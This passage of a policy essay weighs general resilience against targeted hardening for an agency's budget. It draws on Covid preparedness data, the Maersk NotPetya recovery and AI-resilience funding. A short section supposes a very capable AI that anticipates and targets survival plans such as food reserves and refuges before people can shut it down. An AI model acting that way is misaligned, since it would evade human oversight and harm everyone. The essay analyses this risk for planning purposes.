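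Some measures that people call resilience fail the test. Wojciech Zaremba, who leads work on AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation, includes finding and patching software vulnerabilities under "cyber-resilience" in *Resilience in the age of AI*. A patch would not have prevented the payments failure, and it does not stop an intruder who has a valid password. In the agency's terms, finding the flaw is search and patching it is targeted hardening. Both may be excellent value, but if the agency spent $20 million of its resilience money on patches, its even split would really be 70 to 30. Zaremba also mentions faster response to attacks, which passes if the responders can deal with any kind of outage.

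### Anticipation and its limits

The political scientist Wildavsky made the classic argument for general measures in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, in which planners predict dangers and prevent them, with resilience, in which people cope with a danger once it appears and learn from it. Banning a risky drug is anticipation, while having a drug industry that can develop treatments for new diseases is resilience. He accepted that society should sometimes prevent large harms in advance, but he thought resilience was usually better. Anticipation works only when the prediction is right, and it uses resources that people could have spent on the danger that actually arrives.

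This argument assumes that people survive their first mistake. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already made an exception for systems in which the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. In those cases, they wrote, people need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. A country can recover from a payments failure and learn from it, but it might not recover from an engineered pandemic or losing control of a very capable AI system.

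The exception makes it hard for the agency to plan for an unlisted route to a disaster that nobody recovers from. Learning from experience would come too late, and planners cannot anticipate a route they have not thought of. The agency can only make such disasters less likely in general, or set up barriers beforehand that work against many causes.

### Prevention, response and resilience as layers

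Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide defenses by the stage at which they act. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Their "resilience" is narrower than the agency's, which also includes response. The probability that a given risk causes extinction is

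*p* = *c* · *g* · *e*,

where *c* is the probability that it causes a catastrophe, *g* the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the probability that the global catastrophe then causes extinction.

Suppose *c* is 10 percent, *g* is 20 percent and *e* is 5 percent, which makes *p* 0.1 percent. Halving any of the three halves *p*, but taking one percentage point off *e* lowers *p* by a fifth, while taking one point off *c* lowers it by only a tenth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask how many times a budget could halve each probability. Probabilities close to 100 percent are often the hardest to halve. For example, a large asteroid does global damage as soon as it hits, so money is better spent on deflecting it or on securing food than on a response between those two stages.

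The cheapest improvements in each layer eventually run out, so a large budget should usually cover all three layers. A small budget may run out before the cheapest improvements in one layer do, and the best plan could then be to spend it all on that layer.

The formula counts only extinction, so an agency that counts any death should favor the earlier layers more than the formula suggests. Halving *c* also halves the number of catastrophes that stop short of extinction, which halving *e* does not do. The formula also leaves out interactions between layers, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment.

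### Refuges

Refuges belong to the last layer. Karim Jebari's *Existential Risks* (2015), a different paper from Bostrom's of the same name, proposes them as protection against unforeseen extinction risks. Jebari borrows two practices from engineering. The first is the safety factor, which keeps the load on a structure far below its calculated limit. If calculations show that a bridge can hold 100 tons, engineers might allow only 50, or even 10, and this margin helps no matter which part of the calculations was wrong. The second is a series of barriers, each strong enough to work on its own and different enough from the others that one cause is unlikely to break them all.

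Each refuge would hold about 150 people, with supplies for decades, indoor farming and a small nuclear reactor. People would live there at all times, because anyone who fled there during an epidemic might bring the disease with them. Crews would change every year or so, after some weeks of quarantine. Jebari compares the cost to that of a $2 billion submarine with a crew of 155. Even at ten times that price, a refuge would cost far less than a Moon colony for 80 people, which he estimates at $700 billion.

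The submarine costs 20 times the agency's budget, and a refuge may add little. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite Nick Beckstead's argument that isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters limit the benefit of building more. Refuges also don't help with smaller disasters such as the payments failure. Scattered food stockpiles, which Jebari calls promising, look like a better purchase for the agency because they are fairly cheap and would also help in less extreme emergencies.

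### What Covid-19 revealed about preparedness

The Global Health Security Index scores countries out of 100 on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, and on wider conditions such as government effectiveness. The index came out in October 2019, just before Covid-19 appeared. Its scores had seemed to predict how countries coped with earlier diseases. New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre reports that the proportion of deaths due to communicable diseases fell by 4.8 percent for each 10-point rise in the score.

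*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, an early study covering pandemic deaths up to July 2020, found only a weak correlation in the wrong direction (*r* = 0.31), with higher-scoring countries tending to report more deaths. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* notes that most published attempts to assess the index concluded that it had failed its first real test.

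Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that across the larger European Union countries and the UK, the correlation between score and deaths per person fell from 0.52 early in the pandemic to about zero by the end of 2020 and −0.55 by July 2021. The early correlation may have been positive simply because the virus reached well-connected countries first.

Poor data and age differences also distorted the early comparisons. Countries with weak testing sometimes undercounted deaths by a factor of 50 or 100, and countries with older populations were more vulnerable however well they had prepared. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, corrected for both problems in 183 countries. They estimated all deaths above the normal level, then divided them by the number expected if each age group had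 died of Covid-19 at the US rate. The correlation between deaths and the index was 0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* also found a reversal after correcting for missing cases. A 10 percent higher score was associated with an infection rate about 9 percent lower 300 days after a country's first reported case.

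The matter is not settled. A correlation of −0.39 means the index accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation between countries. Ledesma and colleagues could not reproduce their result with excess-death estimates from WHO or *The Economist*, and some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps publish the index.

The most serious doubt is that the index may mostly measure wealth and stable institutions. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 59 countries and found that higher scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link weakened when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, but with so few countries in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

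Separate parts of the index tell the agency more than the total does. These are some of the correlations that Ledesma and colleagues found with their age-adjusted measure of deaths, where a more negative number means fewer deaths in better-prepared countries:

| Capacity | Correlation with deaths |
|---|---|
| Effective government | −0.60 |
| Adequate infrastructure | −0.52 |
| Capacity of clinics and hospitals | −0.41 |
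| Laboratory capacity for priority diseases | −0.15 |
| Immunization | −0.14 |
| Practicing response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 |

Broad capacities did better than preparations for named diseases, as we would expect from the test for general measures. But these figures are not adjusted for income, and rich countries tend to have better hospitals and infrastructure. The measures in the last two rows are also general, but they show almost no relationship with deaths, so a measure can pass the test and still not work.

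Despite low average scores, islands had about 59 age-adjusted excess deaths per 100,000 people in 2020 and 2021, compared with 155 elsewhere. Many closed their borders, which limits the spread of almost any infection and requires little knowledge of the particular virus. The agency can similarly pay for systems that operators can quickly cut off from one another.

### A shipping company without computers

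A cyberattack on the shipping company Maersk shows the effect of manual operation more directly. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread through a tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software and disabled Maersk's computers around the world. The company's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said it reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. In the meantime, staff handled about 80 percent of the normal volume by hand.

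Maersk still lost an estimated $250 million to $300 million, but without the manual work, the drop in volume could have been up to five times as large. The staff did not need to know how the software had got in, so they could have worked manually after any other failure that disabled the computers.

Maersk had a usable backup largely by luck. It rebuilt its network from the one surviving copy of a crucial directory, on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had taken offline before the software could reach it. The company had not effectively limited how far an infection could reach, so a single one spread to many offices. This is one case, and it became famous partly because the recovery was so fast, so the agency can't use it to estimate how often manual operation succeeds.

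### What funders were paying for in 2025 and 2026

The OpenAI Foundation runs one of the largest programs called "AI resilience". Zaremba wrote that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants, and that the foundation expected to invest over $1 billion across several programs within a year. *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026) refers to a $25 billion "AI resilience" bet, but according to Zaremba, that sum also covers life sciences and curing disease, and the foundation will spend it over an unspecified number of years.

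| Program | Amount | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | Over $130 million in first grants | Biological threats, cyberattack, model safety, effects on young people |
| OpenAI, cyber defense | $10 million in credits for its services | Cyberattack |
| OpenAI Foundation, People-First AI Fund | $50 million, and another $50 million committed for 2026 | Community organizations |
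| UK government, Systemic Safety Grants, opened in 2024 | £8.5 million | Research on deepfakes, cyberattacks and unexpected failures of AI systems |

Most of this money is for named areas of risk. The $10 million in credits listed in Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program* is all for cyber defense. Zaremba does not divide the $130 million among the foundation's four areas, so nobody can calculate from his figures what share goes to general capacity.

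Some of the work within those areas is fairly general. The foundation wants biological defenses that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. These would help against an unlisted disease, but not against a banking failure. Research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions is broader in another way, because a system that does not try to cause harm will not look for an unlisted route of attack, although it could still cause an accident.

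The People-First AI Fund is the closest example of funding that isn't tied to a specific threat. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 groups, an average of about $195,000 each. But the fund exists to strengthen communities and widen access to AI, so counting all of it as preparation for emergencies would be hard to justify.

Governments also pay for much general capacity that isn't labeled as AI resilience. The European Union's preparedness strategy of March 2025, for instance, encourages households to keep at least 72 hours of supplies, which would help in the payments failure or a flood. Before the agency buys more of anything, it should find out what hospitals, utilities and emergency services already have.

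### More capable AI and shared networks

A much more capable AI system might defeat general measures too. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a deliberate actor trying to reach everyone can anticipate people's survival plans and respond to them. Such an actor could target food reserves and refuges as well.

General measures are still worth buying against weaker systems, human attackers and accidents, but each dollar prevents less harm. Suppose $2 billion of the agency's $10 billion of expected harm comes from systems that general measures cannot stop. The first million dollars spent on resilience, which removes 1 percent of the harm it can affect, then prevents about $80 million of harm instead of $100 million. Some measures may also help while a dangerous system is still weak enough for people to shut it down. An alarm that responds to unusual effects could reveal the system, and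 limits on its reach could give people more time.

General measures also often depend on the same networks as the systems they are supposed to replace. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of keeping the plan for a power outage on a computer. A hospital's emergency telephones may use its ordinary internet connection, and a warehouse full of food may be little use if its only inventory is online. AI adds a new form of the problem, because the software that checks for failed payments could run on the same model as the agents that make the payments.

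Two defenses offer much less protection together when they depend on the same thing. If two measures each fail 10 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, both fail together 1 percent of the time. If half of each measure's failures instead come from a cloud service that both rely on, they fail together about 5 percent of the time, even though each still fails only 10 percent of the time. The agency can look for such links with drills in which a hospital or bank disconnects its network for a day and works from its backups.

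### When "unknown risks" protect a budget

Unlisted routes are also a convenient excuse for spending, because nobody can rule out that the next surprise will be the one a program was built for. The sign of misuse is a manager who cites "unknown risks" but cannot name any result that would justify a smaller budget. Such a manager says the program is working or a disaster is overdue when few unlisted incidents occur, and asks for more money when many do.

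The agency can guard against this by writing down, before it pays for a measure, what would lead it to spend less. A hospital that receives money for manual operation might have to run for two days without its network, and lose the next payment if it fails twice. The agency can do the same for its total spending on resilience. Under its existing plan, it would move $10 million from resilience to hardening if only one of the next 20 incidents comes by an unlisted route, and a general warning about the unknown would not justify ignoring that result.
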